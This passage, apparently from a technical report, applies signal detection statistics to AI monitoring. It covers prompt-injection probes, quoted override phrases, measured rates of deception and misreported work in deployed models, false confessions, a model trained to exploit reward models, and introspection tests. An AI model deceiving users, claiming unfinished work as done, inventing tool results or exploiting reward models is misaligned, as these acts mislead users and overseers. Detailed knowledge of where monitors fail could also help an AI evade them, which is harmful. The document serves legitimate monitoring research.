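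### Correcting the probe's built-in base rate

A probe trained by logistic regression learns the base rate of its training data. If the fit is good, its raw score is approximately

ln[pₜ / (1 − pₜ)] + ln(likelihood ratio)

where pₜ is the share of true cases in training. With balanced classes, pₜ is 0.5 and the first term is zero. The default threshold of 0.5 then flags every case with a likelihood ratio above 1, which is the best rule if half the traffic consists of true cases and both errors cost the same.

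To adapt the probe to a different base rate, the operator changes the constant b, also called the intercept:

new b = b + ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[pₜ / (1 − pₜ)]

For a probe trained on balanced classes, correcting for the base rate lowers b by 4.60 at a base rate of 1% and by 6.91 at 0.1%. Keeping b fixed and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 or 0.999, respectively, produces the same alarms. Like any change in b, the correction moves the criterion and leaves sensitivity unchanged. If a miss and a false alarm carry different losses, the best threshold on the corrected probability is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two losses.

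Kale and Vishwanath weighted the classes equally when they trained their repaired injection probe, so its default threshold is set for a base rate of 50%. The training data for their standard probe contained roughly 5,000 positives and 12,000 to 19,000 negatives per model, a base rate of 20% to 31%. Both base rates are far above the 1% they assume for live traffic. Adapting a probe trained at a 25% base rate to 1% would mean lowering b by 3.50.

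The correction is only as accurate as the probe's probabilities. A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training data so closely that its raw scores are too extreme, and new kinds of input can shift those scores. So the operator should still measure the false-alarm rate on harmless traffic after changing b.

### A cheap filter before a second check

In the system Kale and Vishwanath study, an alarm only sends the tool output to a slower second check, such as another language model. They estimated how many checks would be needed if 1% of tool outputs carried an attack. The figures are medians over six models in applications seen during training. The last column is the 10,000 attacks per million outputs divided by the number of checks. This is an upper limit on the probe's precision because it assumes the probe catches every attack.

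| Threshold | Probe | Checks per million outputs | Successful attacks flagged | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | Standard | 315,000 | 100% | 3% |
| Default of 0.5 | Repaired | 74,000 | 99% | 14% |
| Flags 1% of harmless training traffic | Standard | 20,000 | 79% | 50% |
| Flags 1% of harmless training traffic | Repaired | 21,000 | 95% | 48% |

The number of checks also depends on what the harmless traffic contains. Kale and Vishwanath project that if a quarter of ordinary outputs contained an instruction meant for a human reader, the default threshold would require 463,000 checks with the standard probe and 139,000 with the repaired one.

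A second check makes a much higher false-alarm rate acceptable, because a false alarm now leads to an extra check instead of a blocked task. This lowers β in the formula for the best threshold. If missing an attack is 999 times as bad as running an unnecessary check and the base rate is 0.1%, β is 1, and the default threshold of a probe trained on balanced classes is the best one.

Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless cases, and a second check catches 95% of the attacks it receives and flags 1% of the harmless cases. At a base rate of 0.1%, only 1.9% of the filter's alarms are right. The second check examines only those flagged cases, so its base rate is 1.9%, and 64% of its alarms are right. If it ran on all traffic instead, 8.7% of its alarms would be right, and it would have to examine about 20 times as many cases. The two stages together catch 90% of attacks,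 compared with 95% for either alone.

This calculation assumes that the second check is no more likely to flag harmless cases that the filter flagged than other harmless cases. If it flagged 10% of the harmless cases it received instead of 1%, the final precision would be 15%. Attacks that the filter misses never reach the second check, so the filter's threshold also limits the hit rate of the whole system. Kale and Vishwanath assume that the second check recognises every attack it receives, so their estimates of how many attacks are stopped are optimistic.

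Kramár and colleagues tested a system with two thresholds on the probe. It treats prompts below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as attacks, and sends only the prompts in between to a language model. The upper threshold needs a very low false-alarm rate because the language model doesn't check those alarms. The lower one can allow more false alarms if the operator can handle the extra checks.

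Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. Kramár and colleagues report that a combined system can have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. These figures come from a test set with many attacks and difficult harmless prompts, so the share of real traffic between the thresholds could differ.

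The base-rate problem also affects the language model, Flash. On the short test prompts, Flash caught 91% of attacks and flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, 23% of its alarms would be correct. The selected probe caught the same share of attacks but flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests, so only 12% of its alarms would be correct at that attack rate.

### What base rates are known

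The best available figure for how common injections are comes from the public web. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages from the Common Crawl archive for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and reviewed the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000, and on 285 of 24.8 million hosts. At the per-page rate, a probe with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 1,300 false alarms for each correct one.

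The true rate is probably higher, because a search for fixed phrases misses attacks with different wording. Even if the search missed nine out of ten attacks, precision would be only 0.8%. But many of the confirmed cases are not attacks on an agent's user. Some are attempts by site owners to stop AI systems from copying their content, for example by telling a model to return random numbers.

With a base rate this low, false alarms must be very rare for even about half of the matches to be right. Of the 20,350 pages the search matched, 48% contained a real injection, and the share was that high only because the search wrongly matched about one page in 110,000.

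An agent's base rate may be very different from the web's because its inputs are not a random sample of web pages. Kale and Vishwanath note that their assumed rate of 1% is higher than estimates for web pages but close to an estimate for résumés, where applicants have an obvious reason to influence an AI screener. Operators of recruitment tools and browsing agents should therefore expect very different precision from the same probe.

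Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report rates of deception in real ChatGPT use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They replay earlier conversations using a new model, estimate how often it will misbehave, and compare the estimates with what happens after release. OpenAI now uses this method in its safety reviews, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The next table gives rates for GPT-5.4 after release, with the precision of a probe that has a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate.

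| Behaviour | Rate per 100,000 turns | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting information as true while reasoning that it is not | 322.3 | 24% |
| Claiming to have finished work that is unfinished | 259.1 | 20% |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 206.8 | 16% |
| Reasoning explicitly that it is in an evaluation | 2.2 | 0.2% |

A language model labelled these turns, so the rates include its errors. If q is the share of turns that the labelling model flags, and H and F are its own hit and false-alarm rates, then q = pH + (1 − p)F, and therefore

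p = (q − F) / (H − F)

If the hit rate were 90% and the false-alarm rate 0.1%, the measured rate of 0.207% for tool results would correspond to a true rate of 0.12%. For the rarest behaviour, a false-alarm rate of 0.001% would account for nearly half of the measured rate. The sample also excludes business customers and users of OpenAI's API and its coding agent Codex, and rates may differ in those groups.

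The base rate of evaluation awareness is much higher in tests than in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 stated in its reasoning that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of runs on a set of tests for scheming, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. A monitor for such awareness with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 97% on the tests and 1.7% in ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues also prompted GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations. It flagged at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of evaluations and 5.38% of real conversations. If 1% of the transcripts it screened came from evaluations, about 16% of its alarms would be right. Some of the apparent false alarms came from users who were informally testing the model, so part of the 5.38% may be due to ambiguity about what counts as an evaluation.

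### Reporting precision over a range

Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, since the true rate is usually uncertain. One way to choose the range is to check how far off earlier estimates were. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compared rates of undesirable behaviour measured on WildChat, a public collection of chats, with rates in its own production data. For 95% of the estimates, the two rates were within a factor of about 11 of each other.

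Suppose an evaluator uses public chats to estimate that 0.2% of answers are deceptive. Dividing and multiplying that estimate by 11 gives a range from 0.018% to 2.2%. The table shows the precision of two probes that each catch 95% of deceptive answers.

| False-alarm rate | Precision at 0.018% | Precision at 0.2% | Precision at 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 16% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 15% | 66% | 96% |

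Reporting only 16% for the first probe would hide that its alarms might be mostly right or almost all wrong. The range also shows that the second probe is worth having at any of these base rates. A factor of 11 may still be too small for a new behaviour, because Williams and colleagues' replay of recent conversations underestimated one behaviour by a factor of 21, even though it was usually more accurate than WildChat.

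### How many harmless cases support a low false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate is uncertain too, and when the base rate is low, a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the estimated share of alarms that are right. At a threshold of 90% confidence, Shenoy and colleagues' auditors flagged 2 of the 55 audits of sabotaged projects and none of the 49 audits of honest ones. Both alarms were right, but Shenoy and colleagues decline to conclude that the false-alarm rate is zero.

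Gao's formula for the number of harmless cases needed for a threshold also applies here. With δ at 5%, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6% after 49 independent harmless cases without a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, the auditors' precision could then be anywhere from 0.6% to 100%, even if their hit rate were known exactly.

If a probe raises no false alarms in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n, so an evaluator needs about 3,000 cases to support a rate of 0.1% or lower. The same limit takes about 4,700 cases if the probe raises one false alarm and about 17,000 if it raises ten. 3,000 tool outputs from a hundred sessions provide less evidence than 3,000 from separate sessions.

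To pass such a test reliably, a probe needs a true false-alarm rate far below the limit. At 0.05%, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a false alarm. At 0.01%, the chance would be 74%.

At the base rate Khodayari and colleagues found for web pages, a probe with a 95% hit rate would need a false-alarm rate below 0.0008% for half of its alarms to be right. Supporting the claim that its rate is that low would take a far larger sample, about 390,000 harmless pages without a single false alarm.

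## Comparing the probe with the model's own answers

The second check after a probe's alarm can use the monitored model itself instead of another language model. For instance, an operator can ask the model whether its last answer was a lie. Scoring these replies on the same cases as the probe shows whether information the probe finds in the activations also appears in the model's answers.

### Scoring both on the same cases

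To score the answers, the evaluator puts the same yes-or-no question after every case and records the probabilities that the model gives to the two words:

answer score = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

This score is graded, like the probe's. It is zero when both words are equally likely, so a model that always writes the more probable word has a threshold of zero. AUROC, d' and c can be calculated from the scores as before.

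Written answers alone often give little information, because a model that writes "no" every time has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, even if "yes" was always slightly more probable for the true cases than for the false ones. In the main experiments of Laubrock's study on recognising AI-written text, the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions.

The order in which the prompt names the two options can also change the model's answers. One base model, OLMo 2, labeled 89% of chat messages AI-written with one order and 0% with the other. Laubrock therefore averaged each score over both orders.

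A model may also prefer the word "no" whatever the question. Dong and colleagues measured this preference by reversing questions about whether a tool would help, such as a humidifier in a dangerously wet room. The reversed version asks whether using the tool would be a mistake, so "no" means the model would use it. If t is the model's threshold for the evidence and b is its preference for "no", the ordinary question gives a criterion of t + b and the reversed one gives t − b. Measured criteria of +3.5 and −2.5, for example, give a t of 0.5 and a b of 3. In four of the 16 models tested, b was between 3 and 4 and t was within one unit of zero, so their apparent reluctance to act came mostly from the preference for "no". The other 12 remained reluctant after this correction.

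The next table gives the main patterns an evaluator may find.

| Probe's d' | Answers' d' | Answers' c | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Near 0 | Both discriminate, and the answers are usable as they are |
| High | High | Far from 0 | The answers are biased, and a new threshold on the answer score corrects them |
| High | Near 0 | Any | The answers do not use information that the activations contain |
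| High | Below 0 | Any | The answers rank the cases in reverse, and no threshold helps |
| Near 0 | High | Any | The probe reads the wrong layer or position, or had unsuitable training data |

The probe has an advantage in this comparison because it learned from labelled cases, while the model was only asked a question. A fair test therefore uses sources that were not in the probe's training data. It should also include a classifier that reads only the text, since a probe may do well by picking up simple differences in wording.

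### Probes that discriminate when the answers do not

Laubrock tested six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the assistants their developers made from them by further training (post-training). The models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The table gives d' for each set of texts. The last two columns are medians across the six models, calculated from the reported values.

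| Texts | Probes (median) | Word-count classifier | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 chat messages | 1.35 | 1.73 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 103 newspaper segments | 2.66 | near the maximum | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 238 textbook summaries | 3.70 | near the maximum | +0.2 | 0.0 |

The probes separated the two classes well, but so did classifiers that only counted words. Much of the information therefore lies in ordinary vocabulary and style, and the probes' success does not show that the models had recognised the author. The differences were easy to find, but the models did not use them in their answers.

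Some answers were worse than chance. The post-trained Gemma 3 12B had a d' of −0.81 on the chat messages, meaning it rated an AI message as more AI-like than a human one in only 28% of random pairs. A change of criterion cannot cause this, as was also true of GPT-5.4-mini's ratings in the pilot work.

The reversal may come from cues that hold for one kind of text but not another. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper segments to the chats, the Gemma probes also ranked the chats in reverse, with a median d' of about −0.5. A model that uses the same features for every text can therefore classify newspapers correctly but get chats backwards. Swapping its "human" and "AI" answers would fix the errors on chats but introduce errors on newspapers.

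A training experiment supports this explanation. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of news articles whose labels were either correct or random.

| Test texts | d' after correct labels | d' after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out news | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
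| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training the model on correct labels improved its answers on three sets of texts but made them worse on the chats. A probe trained on the chats still separated them about as well as before (d' of 1.32, compared with 1.42 in the base model). The model's answers about individual chats now followed the scores of a news probe from the base model, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The training had evidently taught the model to base its answers on a signal it already had, and on the chats that signal was negatively related to the correct labels.

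Labelled examples in the prompt helped less. Sixteen examples reliably raised d' in 8 of 11 model conditions on the chats, but the post-trained Gemma 3 4B reached a d' of only −0.27.

Laubrock found a similar gap for true and false statements, a task closer to lie detection. The test used 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes on all six base models separated true from false perfectly. But the models' own answers had a d' of only 0.80 for the OLMo 2 base model and −0.88 for the Apertus base model, and both models answered "false" almost every time.

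Results from probes trained only on statements without a negation hint at the cause. On negated statements, these probes had a d' of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus, so their output seems to have depended on whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". The base models' answers may have followed the same signal. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, the answers' d' rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus, the latter being the highest value the test could measure.

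A probe cannot show what the model uses, so Laubrock also exchanged activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of the same model. On the textbook summaries, d' was 0.43 for the Apertus base model and −0.04 for the fine-tuned version. Halfway through the network, replacing the fine-tuned version's activations for the summary with the base model's had little effect (d' = −0.11). Replacing its activations for the question and the answer prompt that followed restored d' to 0.41. By that depth, the difference between the two versions therefore lay in how they turned the text into an answer. In earlier layers, the activations for the summary also contributed.

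### Telling the model the base rate

Telling a model how common the target is may also change the criterion of its answers. Laubrock added a sentence to the prompt stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. This sentence contains no information about any particular text, so ideally it would change c but not d'.

Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion (c) in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI", and reliably in 42. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so c could not move. Sensitivity (d') changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 28 comparisons. The 14 comparisons in which the answers varied enough at both shares provide the clearest test. In these, c moved reliably in all 14 and d' in only 3.

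The sentence therefore acted mainly on the criterion, but the size of the effect was hard to predict. By the formula for correcting a probe's built-in base rate, a change from 20% to 80% should add ln 16, or 2.77, to every answer score. The change added between 0.18 and 1.40 in base models. It added between 3.67 and 10.93 in five of the six post-trained models, and in some of these the increase varied widely between texts. Part of the difference between base and post-trained models arises because post-trained models generally give more extreme probabilities. The shift also depended on the wording, and naming the human share first cut it from 10.65 to 5.61 in Gemma 3 4B.

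An operator who needs a particular false-alarm rate should therefore use harmless cases to set a threshold on the answer score, as with a probe. Setting a threshold does not change how the cases are ranked, whereas adding a sentence about the base rate to the prompt may.

### Admissions from models with nothing to admit

Models sometimes admit to traits they do not have. These false admissions are a problem because a model's "yes" is most persuasive when it is an admission. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B and two Qwen models 40 questions about each of four hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves over rival systems. Nobody had trained these models to show the behaviours. Llama admitted to them in 17.5% to 20% of the questions, depending on the behaviour, and the Qwen models in 0% to 2.5%.

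These false-alarm rates limit how strong the evidence from an admission can be. An admission multiplies the odds that the trait is present by H/F. This factor is at most 5 if Llama falsely admits to the trait 20% of the time, and at most 40 if it does so 2.5% of the time. It reaches these limits only if a version with the trait would always admit to it. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the trait is present, an admission raises that to at most 36% at the 20% rate and 82% at the 2.5% rate.

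In practice, the hit rate can be far below 100%. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama the same 22 questions as a version that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. The correct answer for the trained version was "yes" on 11 of the questions. It said "yes" to three of those 11, and the ordinary Llama said "yes" to four.

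The untrained model serves as a matched negative on these questions, and it made admissions about as often as the trained model, which had an objective to admit. The hit rate is 27% and the false-alarm rate is 36%, so d' is slightly below zero, although 11 questions are too few to distinguish it from zero. The trained model also falsely admitted to a secret objective of taking over the world. In its eight wrong denials, it may have been hiding its actual objective or may have been unable to report it.

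The rate of false confessions differs greatly between models. On 11 questions about deliberately underperforming in tests, Llama 3.3 70B made three false confessions and Llama 3.1 8B made six, while Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI made none. An auditor therefore needs the false-confession rate of the same base model on the same questions.

False admissions can also spoil a probe's training data, because a probe trained on a model's admissions may learn to detect the model's readiness to say "yes". When collecting training data for their Did-You-Lie probe, Cooney and colleagues discarded cases in which a model had answered honestly and then confessed to lying.

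### Steering as a test of the criterion

Steering means adding a fixed direction to a model's activations while it runs. If h is the list of activations at one layer, v the direction and λ the strength, the model continues from h + λv. A probe at that layer then gives the score

w · (h + λv) + b = (w · h + b) + λ(w · v)

The last term is the same for every case, so steering, like a change in b, changes the probe's criterion but cannot change its d'.

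Steering can affect the model's answers differently from the probe's scores, because the later layers are not linear. If steering shifts the answer score by the same amount for every case, it only makes "yes" more or less likely. If it raises the score more for true cases than for harmless ones, the answers discriminate better. An evaluator can distinguish these effects by comparing the AUROC of the answer scores with and without steering. Steering with a random direction of the same length is a necessary control, because almost any disturbance can change some answers.

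Dong and colleagues took their direction from a probe that predicted whether a model would say "yes" to their tool questions. On the When2Call benchmark, this direction moved the criterion towards calling the tool in all five models they examined most closely, and furthest in the Mistral model described earlier. Accuracy changed by at most four points. In three of the five models, the criterion moved at least three times as far as it did with random directions.

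Dong and colleagues considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value, so the fact that d' stayed roughly constant is weaker evidence. They then trained four models to imitate the answers of their own steered copies and tested them on new questions. For comparison, they trained the same four models on the correct answers.

In the table, sensitivity is the slope of a model's rate of "yes" answers against the strength of the evidence for using the tool. The criterion is the strength of evidence at which the model answers "yes" half the time, so a model with a high criterion needs strong evidence to act.

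| Model | Sensitivity before | After imitating steered copy | After correct answers | Criterion before | After imitating steered copy | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

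Imitating the steered copy moved the criterion by one to more than four units, but no change in sensitivity was statistically significant. On five other benchmarks, AUROC stayed within 0.02 of its previous value. Training on correct answers raised the sensitivity of all four models by factors of 1.6 to 4.3 and moved the criterion close to zero. Accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points with the correct answers and by one to five points with the steered copy.

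Dong and colleagues also compared steering with adding a constant to the score of one answer word. They chose the constant using 50 labelled examples. Adding the constant did as well as steering in 19 of 20 tests, so an operator who can read the answer score gains little from this kind of steering.

### Better F1 without better discrimination

*FearCaut-Qwen*, the study of earthquake damage, shows that steering can look like an improvement when it mainly shifts the criterion. A vision-language model graded photographs of 65 buildings as green, yellow or red, where red means unsafe. *FearCaut-Qwen* took a "fear" direction from photographs of frightening scenes that contained no damaged buildings and added it to the model's activations.

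| | Unsafe buildings graded red (of 37) | Other buildings graded red (of 28) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | +1.35 |
| Fear direction | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Random direction | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | +0.90 |
| No steering, threshold lowered to give 38 red grades | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

Steering with the fear direction raised the average F1 across the three grades by 0.174. Most of the buildings were unsafe, so grading more of them red was bound to raise F1. The study concludes that steering shifted the criterion but did not improve discrimination.

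The drop in d' from 1.52 to 1.03 in the first two rows does not reliably show how much steering reduces sensitivity. Without steering there were no false alarms, so the value of 1.52 depends on the log-linear correction. A single false alarm among the 28 other buildings would have lowered it to 1.03. The unsteered model's own d' also fell to 0.53 when the study lowered its threshold without changing the activations.

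A fairer comparison holds the number of red grades constant. At 38 red grades, steering found 28 unsafe buildings and the lower threshold found 25. The study presents this result as a practical advantage of steering, but a difference of three buildings could easily be due to chance.

Other details suggest that steering changed the evidence the model reported as well as its threshold for grading a building red. Lowering a threshold can only move grades towards red, but two of the 40 grades that changed moved towards green. The model describes each building before grading it, and steering during the description alone produced 94% of the increase in detected unsafe buildings. The steered descriptions gave the same type of construction as the unsteered ones for only 27 of the 65 buildings.

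### Detecting an injected concept or saying yes more often

Researchers can also use steering to test whether a model can report on its own activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. To make a direction for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted only if the model did this before using the word in any other way. Without an injection, it never reported one in 100 trials.

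These rates give a d' of about 1.8 and a c of about +1.7, which would normally indicate real sensitivity with a very strict criterion. But d' can increase here without any detection, because only the true cases contain an injection. If the injection makes the model more inclined to say "yes" to any question, the hit rate rises and the false-alarm rate stays at zero. In most tests, such a tendency would raise both rates.

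The comparison needs a control question whose correct answer is "no", asked while the injection is active. Lindsey injected the same directions during unrelated yes-or-no questions and found no increase in "yes" answers, which rules out a general tendency to agree. Requiring the model to name the injected concept does not rule out a more specific bias, because steering towards "bread" makes the model more likely to mention bread whether or not it has noticed the injection.

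Another of Lindsey's prompts shows what such a bias can look like. When the model was asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials. These rates would give a d' of 0.64, but Lindsey judged that only two of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models and added questions much closer to the original. They asked Qwen3-235B whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The table shows how much d' at one layer depends on the choice of control. All three values of d' use the same hit rate, 53.9%, which is the share of injections the model reported at that layer. This hit rate is an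 average over several injection strengths, while the rates for the two absurd questions come from the highest strength, so the comparison is approximate.

| Control | "Yes" answers | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no injection | 0 of 30 | 2.2 |
| Trump and the cow, with injection | 16.3% | 1.1 |
| Feeling of having hands, with injection | 29% | 0.7 |

Like Lindsey, Lederman and Mahowald found little bias on simple unrelated questions, but they did find bias when the question resembled the original. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. They conclude that a bias specific to the prompt explains the answers at those layers. At other layers, including the one in the table, the original question still drew more "yes" answers than any control, which they take as evidence of detection.

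The stricter controls may remove some real detection along with the bias. A model that detected an anomaly but could not identify it might answer yes to any question about a strange experience. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect injections this way, without access to their content. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, the wrong concept was "apple" in 75% of cases. Putting the injected word into the conversation beforehand raised the rate of correct naming more than the rate of detection.

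The models may also detect more injections than they report. In trials where a model answered "no", Lederman and Mahowald estimated the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the activations at each layer. Injection often raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers, and the last layers lowered it again. On simple questions where the answer was obviously "no", injection lowered the ratio. This fits a strict criterion for reporting. The questions about hands and the cow would be a harder test, however, because they also produced false reports.

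Training affects this criterion. Lindsey also tested versions of the Claude models that Anthropic had trained to refuse less, and some of them often reported injections that had not happened. Lindsey ranked the models by H − F, which depends on both the criterion and sensitivity, as balanced accuracy does.

A direction that only lowers the threshold for reporting would turn some missed injections into reported ones, but it would also produce more "yes" answers when there is no injection and more "yes" answers to the question about hands. To show that a direction improves detection, researchers would have to measure all three rates with and without it and find that z(H) rises by more than z(F) does for each control.

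## Measuring whether confidence tracks correctness

If a monitor's confidence is higher for correct decisions than for wrong ones, an operator can use it to choose which decisions to review. Psychologists who study metacognition, people's knowledge of their own thinking, measure how well confidence tracks correctness with meta-d', which is on the same scale as d'. For a single probe, meta-d' adds no independent evidence, because the probe's confidence normally comes from the same score as its decision. Meta-d' can be informative when the confidence comes from elsewhere, such as the monitored model's own rating.

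### Decisions about cases and decisions about decisions

The first-level decision is whether the case is an injection, a lie or a test. The second-level decision is how likely that answer is to be right. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) distinguishes three properties of such confidence judgments. Bias is the overall level of confidence, sensitivity is how well confidence separates correct decisions from wrong ones, and efficiency is that sensitivity relative to first-level performance.

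If ratings above some cut-off count as high confidence, the second-level hit rate is the share of correct decisions made with high confidence, and the second-level false-alarm rate is the share of wrong decisions made with high confidence. Moving the cut-off traces a second-level ROC curve. The area under it, AUROC2, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

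The formula for d' assumes normal distributions with equal spread, so it does not suit these two rates. Fleming and Lau point out that if the first-level evidence meets this assumption, the confidence levels for correct and wrong decisions do not. *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) proposed meta-d', a measure that avoids this problem. Meta-d' is the first-level d' that an ideal observer, which uses all the evidence behind the decision to set its confidence, would need to produce the observed ratings. The ratio meta-d'/d' measures efficiency, and a value of 1 means that the ratings are as informative as the first-level evidence allows.

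### Estimating meta-d' from confidence counts

The counts below come from the example in *fit_meta_d_MLE*, a program by Maniscalco, Lau and Craddock that estimates meta-d'. They are relabelled as the decisions of an injection monitor that rates its confidence from 1 to 3.

| | "Harmless", 3 | "Harmless", 2 | "Harmless", 1 | "Injection", 1 | "Injection", 2 | "Injection", 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
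| Harmless documents | 60 | 30 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Injections | 4 | 6 | 11 | 13 | 23 | 61 |

The monitor flags 97 of 118 injections and 12 of 112 harmless documents, so d' is 2.17 and c is +0.16. It gives its highest confidence to 61% of its correct decisions and 15% of its wrong ones.

To estimate meta-d', the program tries a value and places two normal curves that far apart. It keeps the decision threshold's relative position, c/d', constant and adds confidence cut-offs on both sides. It uses these to calculate how often correct and wrong decisions should receive each rating, then adjusts meta-d' and the cut-offs to make the observed ratings as probable as possible. Landy describes a variant that keeps the likelihood ratio at the threshold constant instead, which makes little difference when c is near zero.

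For these counts, meta-d' is about 2.2 and the ratio is about 1.0. The standard error of meta-d' is about 0.3 because the monitor made only 33 wrong decisions.

### Why calibration error and AUROC2 can mislead

Developers often evaluate confidence by its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses two hypothetical models to show that calibration error doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One model always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. The other is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when right and 60% when wrong. Its confidence identifies every error, yet its calibration error is 16 percentage points.

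AUROC2 directly measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect judgements, but it also depends on the difficulty of the first-level task and on the criterion. For an ideal observer with a neutral criterion, AUROC2 is 0.66 at a d' of 1, 0.80 at a d' of 2 and 0.90 at a d' of 3, although meta-d'/d' is 1 in all three cases. At a d' of 2, with equal numbers of true and harmless cases, moving the threshold one unit from the midpoint lowers AUROC2 from 0.80 to 0.75.

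A general tendency towards high confidence does not affect AUROC2 in theory, but it can in practice because an overconfident rater uses fewer levels of the scale. In the example above, AUROC2 is 0.79 with three confidence levels. If the monitor gave a 3 whenever it now gives a 2, AUROC2 would fall to 0.71, even though every first-level decision would stay the same.

### Why a probe's own score adds nothing

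Suppose a probe raises an alarm when its score reaches t, and its confidence is the distance between the score and t. An alarm then has high confidence if the score is at least t + k, for some chosen k. If H(t) and F(t) are the hit and false-alarm rates at threshold t,

share of correct alarms with high confidence = H(t + k) / H(t)

share of false alarms with high confidence = F(t + k) / F(t)

All four rates on the right come from the probe's ordinary ROC curve. For cases without an alarm, the same argument applies with the miss and correct-rejection rates at t and t − k. The first-level scores and the threshold therefore determine the second-level curve, whatever the shape of the score distributions.

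The probe in the first section flagged 95% of injections and 30% of harmless documents at the lax threshold, and 60% and 3% at the strict one. If we count alarms that reach the strict threshold as high-confidence, then 63% of correct alarms (60/95) and 10% of false alarms (3/30) are high-confidence. We can calculate both percentages from the flag rates at the two thresholds, without collecting any confidence ratings.

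If attack and harmless scores are normal with equal spread, meta-d' equals d'. Otherwise, the ratio meta-d'/d' can differ from 1 even when confidence loses no evidence. Fomin's probes caught 94.5% of agentic attacks at a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, and 24.3% at a stricter threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. If alarms above the stricter threshold count as high-confidence, 26% of correct alarms and 9% of false alarms qualify. Fitting meta-d' to the alarms alone gives about 1.0, compared with a d' of 3.30. Confidence here is the score itself, so the ratio of 0.3 does not mean that confidence loses 70% of the evidence. The ratio is low only because the harmless scores have a much wider spread.

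### A design for an injection monitor

A separate source of confidence may contain evidence that the probe's score lacks. Fleming and Lau describe a model with two samples of evidence for each case, one for the decision and one for the confidence rating. If the samples are perfectly correlated, the second adds nothing. If two probes each have a d' of 2 and their scores have a correlation of 0.5 among attacks and among harmless cases, the best combination of the scores has a d' of 2.31. With uncorrelated scores, it would be 2.83. Meta-d' can exceed d' if the confidence rating uses better evidence than the decision.

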